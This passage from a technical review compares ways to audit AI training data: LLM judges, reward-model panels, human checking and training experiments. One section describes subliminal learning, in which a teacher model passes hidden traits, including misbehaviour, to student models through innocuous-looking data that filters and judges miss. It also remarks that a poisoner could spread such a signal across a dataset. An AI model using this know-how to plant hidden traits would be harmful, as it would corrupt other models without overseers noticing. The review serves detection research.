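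| Judge | Damage detected, general conversations | Damage detected, school maths | Accuracy on undamaged maths items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63–65% | 41–55% | 96–97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65–69% | 49–68% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47–53% | 9–10% | 90–91% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly marked 98% of the original maths answers but missed between a third and a half of the planted faults. High accuracy on a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. In one run on general conversations, it missed every violation of the requested format. Some of the misses may be defensible, because a model rather than a person confirmed that each change made the item worse.

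It's hard to tell from this how much judges have improved since 2024, because the two benchmarks plant different errors. Even within *MAWILE*, using a different model to write the errors changed detection rates by an average of 7.5 points. Auditors should measure detection rates by planting the kind of error they are worried about, rather than rely on published rates.

Longer documents look harder still. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, the best model identified 39.1% of the errors, even when allowed to name ten suspect passages per paper. Errors inserted by GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dev and colleagues planted violations in 16 transcripts of AI agents at work. Three judges caught 14 of them and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, but the difference could easily be due to chance with so few transcripts. People had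 to repair 14 of the 16 altered transcripts before the test, so generating realistic faults automatically isn't easy. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which plants faults in the work of research agents, keeps each edit small and plausible, and first checks that the original doesn't already have the fault.

Doddapaneni, Hassell, Dev and their colleagues didn't test people on the same errors. FBI's student reviewers vetted the planted faults, but they could see the original answers. The earlier figures for crowdworkers and timed reviewers come from different material, so they can't be compared directly with these detection rates. An auditor could measure how many errors people catch, with little extra work, by mixing a few dozen damaged records into the sample that reviewers read without telling them which ones.

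### A trait hidden in ordinary-looking data

All these tests assume that a flawed record has something wrong with it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a dataset can change a model in unwanted ways even if no record does. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A hidden instruction tells a "teacher" model that it loves, say, owls. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers.
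2. A filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
3. A "student" model trains on the lists without seeing the hidden instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the model did before training. Teacher models trained to misbehave also passed on their misbehavior, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

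*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student only if both share a base model, the model before post-training. Most of the signal is in "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. If the student's training skips those tokens, the trait mostly disappears.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open models. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but vanished when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt (the rate before training was 8.9%). They couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning process, which Cloud and colleagues used to produce the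 effect reliably. So the same dataset may be harmless for one model and not for another, and an auditor can't tell which from the data alone. The clearest warning sign is that the model being trained was built from the same base model as the one that wrote the data.

### What inspection found

Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects, and GPT-4o-mini discarded every paraphrase it judged unfaithful to the original. GPT-5-mini then rechecked a sample of the accepted ones and rejected only about 2%. The researchers read flagged examples and found no systematic change in meaning. Training on the paraphrases still raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and by 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins.

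The effect was smaller for some animals. Eagles gained 11.1 points, elephants and wolves gained only 2 to 3, and the result for owls wasn't statistically significant. Nobody checked a random sample of the paraphrases by hand, so it isn't certain that a careful reader would have found nothing. But the judges were asked whether each paraphrase was faithful, and it usually was.

A judge may do no better when it knows what to look for. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave judges two candidate hidden instructions and asked which one had produced a model's answers. In the hardest case, the judges had to choose between no instruction and one telling the model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully. Amram had already removed any answer that looked harmful.

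The alternative method uses a base model to measure how probable each answer is after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description, then adds up the differences. The table shows AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random group of 30 answers from one source above a group from the other. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Hidden instructions compared | GPT-4.1 as judge | The model that wrote the text | Base-model probabilities |
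|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains, number lists | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Secret harm or none, ordinary answers | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

With a single number list, the base model's AUC for owls and trains was only 0.62. If each list adds a little independent evidence, 30 lists should raise the AUC to about 0.95, and the measured value was almost exactly that. Because each list contains so little of the information, a check that treats lists separately would miss most of it. The method is limited because the auditor has to guess the hidden instruction before testing for it.

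Other attempts to screen such data have mostly failed. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), traits passed to students in all eight new tasks, even after keyword rules and GPT-4.1 had filtered the data. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that methods that estimate each record's influence on the trained model were unreliable for this purpose. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent investigated fine-tuned models and their data, and subliminal learning was the hardest attack for it to detect. Testing the trained student looks more promising. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports almost perfect detection (AUC of at least 0.996) in students from two model families, without advance knowledge of the trait.

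Preference labels can transmit a trait too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had a neutral model write number lists and a judge model with a favourite animal label them as chosen or rejected. Training a student model on these labels generally increased its preference for that animal, and swapping the labels reduced it. However, the chosen lists were those whose probability rose most when the judge had its favourite animal, which isolates the bias far more than ordinary judging would.

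Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score instead and still found the effect in 17 of 46 set-ups. The effect was small and often too weak to change the student's answers. Some judges favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, a pattern that people reading the scores would probably miss. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is another reason to choose an unrelated judge.

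### Looking for patterns across the dataset

Ordinary patterns can also be invisible in a small sample. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 55% of pairs, when 50% would be neutral. In 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the tilt could easily be chance. In 50,000 pairs, the margin is less than half a point. A program can count the words in every record, but the auditor first has to think of checking length.

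Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for patterns without deciding in advance what they might be:

1. They turn both answers into embeddings and subtract one from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, describes each difference using a few of 32 learned features.
3. A language model reads pairs where a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second model checks the description on other pairs.
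4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

These are some of the patterns they found in human choices:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Anthropic-HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
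| Anthropic-HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

A reviewer could approve each of the Anthropic-HH choices against uncertain answers, and the dataset could still teach a model to be overconfident. But such patterns aren't always defects. When Movva and colleagues read the sustainability examples, they found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the prompt, so the annotators' choices made sense. A model trained on those choices might still learn to avoid the topic even where it matters.

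The LMArena pattern is a more obvious problem because people often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. The safety score on RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below chance, to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

This method can't replace checks on individual records. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The features recovered only about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over chance in predicting people's choices, so they miss some of what drives those choices.

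*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares datasets on a preset list of personality traits. It found that votes from arena users didn't favour politer answers, unlike votes in two other datasets. Inverse Constitutional AI, as described by the Munich machine-learning centre MCML, asks a language model to propose principles and summarises preference data as a short list of them. Its developers tested it partly on synthetic feedback with known principles, which is equivalent to planting errors.

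Hidden topics may be detectable in the same way. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) studies biases that pass through open-ended text, even between model families. Filters on individual records don't reliably remove these biases. Jürß and Liò embedded each answer, subtracted the embeddings of clean models' answers to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then looked for the words closest to that average in a large vocabulary.

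With a clean version of the model that wrote the data, a word related to the hidden topic appeared among the 20 nearest words in 97% of cases, with false matches for 7% of other topics. Without that model, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method often finds only a broad category, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. Every dataset in the test carried a single bias throughout, which makes detection easier than in a mixture with a few affected records. Someone who poisons a dataset could spread the signal so that no single record looks suspicious.

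### Which check misses which defect

The table compares the three checks on the defects from the opening section, with hidden traits in a separate row. "Measured" means researchers tested the check on records with reference labels or known faults. "Inferred" means the evidence is indirect, such as agreement between raters or the way the check works. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed so far settles the question.

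| Defect | People reading a sample | Reward model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped label | Inferred: labellers agree on about 62–81% of pairs | Measured: a leading model put the good answer first in 66–98% of RewardBench 2 sets, depending on the domain | Measured: the best judges were right on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs |
| Both answers bad | Inferred: reviewers can report it, but their accuracy is unknown | Inferred: misses it, because the gap only compares answers | Inferred: misses some, because judges often score too generously |
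| Factual error | Measured: crowdworkers caught at most 9–57% | Measured: 85% of RewardBench 2 sets ranked correctly | Measured: GPT-4 Turbo missed 42–76% of planted errors without a reference |
| Unclear prompt | Untested | Inferred: misses it, because it scores the answer | Untested |
| Unsafe content | Inferred: crowdworkers agreed on 67% of safety comparisons | Measured: 97% on RewardBench 2 | Measured: 88% on RewardBench 2, but worse than chance agreement with people on one set of conversations |
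| Visible pattern, such as length | Inferred: a small sample can hide it | Inferred: may have learned the same pattern | Inferred: misses it when judging one record at a time |
| Hidden trait | Untested | Untested | Measured: GPT-4.1 did no better than chance on the secret-harm test |

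## Training experiments on data each method approved

Researchers can compare checks without an answer key by cleaning a dataset with each one, training the same model on each cleaned version, and seeing which model turns out best. If a check removes bad records and keeps good ones, the model should improve. This test is indirect, but it measures something developers care about and can detect harm that isn't visible in any single record.

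### Thirteen ways to clean four datasets

Yeh and Li built a benchmark for this purpose, PrefCleanBench. It covers Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 81,000 pairs built around harmful prompts. Eight of the benchmark's 13 methods look for wrong labels, using the graders described in the opening section. The four checks are GPT-4o, the eight reward models trained on the dataset itself, a majority vote of the six public reward models, and a unanimous vote of the same six. Each check has two versions, one that removes the suspect pairs and one that flips their labels.

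The other five methods use rules of thumb. Two look only at the prompts and keep about 6,000 of them, choosing either those with the most topic tags or the most varied set. The remaining three use a measure called instruction-following difficulty (IFD):

IFD = perplexity of the answer given the prompt / perplexity of the answer alone

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. An IFD above 1 means the prompt doesn't make the answer easier to predict, so the answer may have little to do with the prompt.

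For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen answers and then ran DPO on the pairs. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. The table shows the average reward for some of the methods.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
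| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Panel majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Panel majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole panel, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Models trained on the dataset, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Prompts with the most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that a panel majority disputed was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. The judge's filter did well on three, but on HelpSteer2 it lowered the reward from 6.51 to 5.66, while the panel's filter raised it to 6.83.

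Removing suspect pairs also worked better than flipping their labels, giving a higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. This makes sense if, as in the Anthropic-HH audit, many suspect pairs have some problem other than a swapped label.

### What the panel and the judge disagreed about

To see why the judge did worse, Yeh and Li read 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH, 50 flagged only by the judge and 50 only by the panel. In both groups, the two answers in a pair were usually of similar quality.

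Yeh and Li's explanation concerns pairs where both answers are harmful. A judge forced to choose will back the label about half the time, so about half of these pairs stay in the dataset. The panel's six reward models will cast mixed votes, which Yeh and Li say makes removal more likely. But removal requires a majority, which means at least four votes against the label. If each model voted at random, that would happen only 34% of the time (22 of 64 combinations), so the panel would remove fewer of these pairs than the judge. The panel must have some other advantage, such as a shared preference that happens to go against the label.

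Yeh and Li separately read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the panel majority had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data, while the kept pairs tended to have clear instructions. Some of the flagged pairs also had correct labels. Yeh and Li don't give counts, but the panel seems to have partly filtered out bad prompts, though it never scored the prompts themselves. Vague prompts tend to produce two generic answers, and a reward model can easily score the "wrong" one higher.

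### How much the scores can show

Yeh and Li's second measure was the win-tie rate, which is how often GPT-4o rated a model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained on uncleaned data, over 200 test prompts. On HelpSteer2, the rate was 47% for the model trained on data filtered by the judge and 75% for the one trained on data filtered by the panel.

GPT-4o both cleaned the data and graded the results, which is circular. Any resulting bias should favor the judge's filter, because a model trained on answers GPT-4o likes should write more of them. This makes the judge's poor result on HelpSteer2 more convincing and its 73% on PKU-SafeRLHF less convincing.

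Counting ties as wins also inflates the rates. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each gets a win-tie rate of 65%. Many of the benchmark's rates are between 60% and 70%, with a sampling error of 6 or 7 points. Yeh and Li don't report how often the models tied, so a rate of 65% could mean no improvement. They did compare GPT-4o's verdicts with a human annotator's on 50 prompts and describe the kappa as high, but they don't give the figure.

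The average reward may be biased the other way, in favour of the panel. The scoring model wasn't on the panel, but reward models often have a common origin. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard used the same base model or very similar training data. Yeh and Li picked their panel from that leaderboard. They repeated the scoring with two more reward models. The HelpSteer2 result held with both, but on UltraFeedback one of them ranked the uncleaned data above all 13 cleaned versions.

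Chance may matter even more. On HelpSteer2, removing the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps lowered the average reward to 5.66, but removing 20% left it at 6.53. An IFD method shows a similar jump, from 5.81 to 6.56. There is no obvious reason why removing another 10% would undo the damage, so differences of this size, including the judge's drop of 0.85, may just be noise from training on a small dataset. Yeh and Li report no error bars. The 10% reward-gap result and the judge's result are also identical to three decimal places, at 5.657, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

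Another result is hard to explain if the scores track label quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models disputed cut the average reward almost in half, from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every pair that at least four models disputed raised it to 8.48. Wrong labels should be most common among the pairs that all six disputed, so removing those pairs should have helped.

The panel's advantage is more consistent across training algorithms than across base models. Yeh and Li tried its majority filter with eight algorithms on the four datasets, and the average reward rose in 30 of 32 cases. In one exception, training with CPO on HelpSteer2, the reward fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31, although GPT-4o gave the same model a win-tie rate of 70.5%. With four other base models, the reward rose in 11 of 16 cases, but on HelpSteer2 it fell for three of the four. The same cleaned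 dataset can therefore look better or worse than the original depending on the training set-up.

Yeh and Li didn't include the judge in these further tests, so the comparison between judge and panel depends on one model and one algorithm. The judge was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current judges are far better at recognising correct answers and might do better here too.

The benchmark also lacks a control model trained on a random subset of the same size. It needs one because methods that look only at prompts did surprisingly well. Choosing the prompts with the most tags keeps about 4% of Anthropic-HH without checking any labels, and it had the highest win-tie rate on that dataset, 76%. Cleaning a dataset can evidently improve the trained model for reasons other than removing wrong labels.

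For the same reason, the best amount to remove isn't a good estimate of the flaw rate. Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20–30% works best, which they note matches the known noise in Anthropic-HH. They tested cuts of 10, 20, 30 and 40% with two methods on four datasets. By average reward, the best cut was 10% in four of the eight cases and 20% or 30% in only three. They acknowledge that training results can't measure how many bad pairs a method misses or how many good ones it removes.

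### Chosen answers matter more than the gap

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of grader more directly in an appendix. On the Tulu 3 version of UltraFeedback, a reward model and an LLM judge ranked the answers differently for 10,000 prompts. Models trained on the reward model's selection did better than those trained on the judge's. The paper doesn't give the scores, so the difference could be large or trivial. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored below chance on RM-Bench when style favoured the wrong answer, so its success here doesn't make it a trustworthy auditor.

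The paper's main results are more useful because they help explain what a training test can detect. Pan and colleagues derived the model that DPO would produce in the ideal case, assuming that chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently:

new probability ∝ (share among chosen / share among rejected)^(1/β) × old probability

Here β sets how closely the new model has to stay to the old one. Suppose a certain kind of answer makes up 20% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected ones. With β = 1, DPO doubles its weight relative to answers that are equally common on both sides. Swapping a random 20% of the labels changes the shares to 18% and 12%, so the weight rises by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2. The model still learns the right preference, but less strongly. A training test may therefore show little effect from random label errors, even when there are many. Errors that all go in one direction,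 such as consistently choosing confident answers, change what the model learns.

Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the answers in UltraFeedback, using reward scores as the measure of quality. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers:

| Change to the pairs | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, similar reward gap | 7.1 to 8.7 points |
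| Larger reward gap, same chosen answers | 0.8 to 1.4 points |

If this is right, the reward gap is a weak measure of the property that matters most in training. But a reward model defined quality here and an LLM judge graded the results, so part of the gain may reflect a style that both score highly.

Answer quality matters for instruction data too. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues trained the model to imitate whichever of five answers had the highest reward score. The table shows the model's results on AlpacaEval 2, GSM8K (school maths) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

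| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | School maths | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Best answers, Open Assistant 2 | 18.7 | 78.7 | 71.5 |
| Best answers, UltraFeedback | 35.8 | 79.5 | 74.1 |

Both datasets look excellent on AlpacaEval 2, but on IFEval one made the model worse and the other made no real difference. Pan and colleagues, unlike Yeh and Li, averaged three training runs, so chance is a less likely explanation. But they didn't also train on randomly chosen answers, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reward model's selection.

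### UltraMix and the cost of filtering

Each filter also changes the mix of tasks in a dataset. Djuhera and colleagues' reward model had agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four of their five datasets. To test several filters, they combined the five datasets, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the filtered versions, and averaged each model's scores on 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama average | Llama on IFEval | Qwen average |
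|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mixture, unfiltered | 53.96 | 80.35 | 59.56 |
| Reward filter only | 51.74 | 77.61 | 57.77 |
| Prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 79.74 | 58.18 |
| Prompt-quality and task filters | 52.86 | 79.93 | 58.79 |
| Quality, difficulty and reward filters (170,000 pairs) | 54.16 | 79.38 | 60.48 |
| The same, plus added tasks (190,000 pairs) | 56.04 | 81.13 | 62.05 |

On its own, the reward filter gave the worst results. Yet when Djuhera and colleagues applied it to each of the five datasets separately, the average rose in all ten tests, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The composition of the combined data may explain the difference. The reward model agreed most often with the labels in the code dataset, so a reward filter would keep more of the code and less of everything else. This could leave the combined data poorly balanced even if the filter improves each dataset.

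Combining the quality, difficulty and reward filters gave a slight improvement over Tulu 3 but lowered the IFEval score. Djuhera and colleagues found that the filters had reduced the share of information-seeking prompts from 48.6% in Tulu 3 to 28.5%, and the share of reasoning prompts from 19.0% to 5.8%. These figures are unreliable because, in the same table, the shares of maths and code both fell after the researchers added 17,000 maths and code pairs, which is impossible if the rest of the mixture stayed the same.

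The last step was to add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs that had high reward scores but whose prompts the judge had rated only "average". They made up less than 2% of the final UltraMix mixture, but the Llama average rose from 55.36 to 56.04 and the IFEval score rose from 80.19 to 81.13. The quality filter had excluded these pairs, so it had apparently been discarding useful data.

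UltraMix also beat the Tulu 3 mixture on six other models while being 30% smaller. However, the researchers adjusted the recipe after seeing where the first version fell short, then tested it on the same benchmarks, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

### What human checking added in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues used people and judges together to clean a collection of 40 million preference pairs, and trained reward models on the result. The process had four steps:

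1. People checked a set of pairs, using search engines, language models and code execution where needed, but making the final decision themselves.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs that LLM judges had labelled and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
3. They looked for unchecked pairs similar to those it got wrong. LLM judges labelled these after seeing similar examples with human labels.
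4. After eight rounds, they trained another reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it to help filter the remaining millions automatically.

About 26 million pairs remained. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in total, so people checked well under 1% of the collection.

Liu and colleagues repeated the first round without some parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Filtering new pairs with LLM judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the judges similar human-checked examples added another 0.9.

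It would be easy to conclude that people are much better than judges, but a further experiment complicates that:

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus a model's notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

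Having people just read the answers added 0.4 points, less than the difference of up to 0.6 points between the three batches of data before anyone checked them. Most of the benefit came from giving people time, instructions and tools, so an auditor who skims 200 records shouldn't expect the same benefit.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often each method matched their human-checked labels. On questions with an objective answer, LLM judges alone matched 75% of the labels, people without model assistance 81%, and judges guided by human examples 93%. People made the reference labels with help from language models, so the comparison probably favours methods that combine human and model judgement.

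Flipping labels helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment, unlike in PrefCleanBench, probably because their filter was much more accurate. When they added discarded pairs with the labels reversed, the best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. In a random sample of the flipped pairs, people agreed with the new label 92% of the time, compared with only 57% when an older Skywork reward model did the filtering. At 57%, flipping 100 labels would fix 57 and break 43. Before flipping any labels, an auditor should have people read a sample of the pairs to be flipped, because the decision depends almost entirely on how often people agree with the new labels.

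### Whether better training means correct data

A dataset that trains a better model doesn't necessarily have more accurate labels. Liu and colleagues trained the same reward model on many public datasets and compared the average scores. The model scored 68.8 when trained on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4's labels, and 63.6 when trained on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings. HelpSteer2 is much smaller, which may well explain the gap, but judging by the score alone, one would conclude that its labels are worse. Training on all the datasets combined gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset (69.4).

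Inaccurate data can also be useful, as with the flawed but well-formatted records in *Self-Instruct*. A model trained on such data might score higher on a general-ability benchmark because it learned the format, without the benchmark detecting the false facts it also learned.

Rare defects are even harder to detect this way. If 250 records in a million contain dangerous advice, removing them probably won't change an average over 14 benchmarks, so a filter that finds all of them would look no better than one that finds none. Removing a dataset's bias towards long, confident answers will lower the score if the model that scores the results shares that bias, even though the data has improved.

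Training tests are still the best way to answer some questions, such as whether a filter has removed too much of one task, or whether ordinary-looking data carry a hidden trait. They would be much more informative with a few changes:

- Train on a random subset of the same size as each cleaned dataset.
- Repeat every run with several random seeds.
- Score the models with people, or with questions that have known answers, and not only with relatives of the models that did the cleaning.
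- Plant a known set of errors first, and count how many each method removes.

Reading random samples of the removed and kept pairs would cost far less than most of these training runs. It would also provide the error rates that Yeh and Li say their benchmark can't measure.
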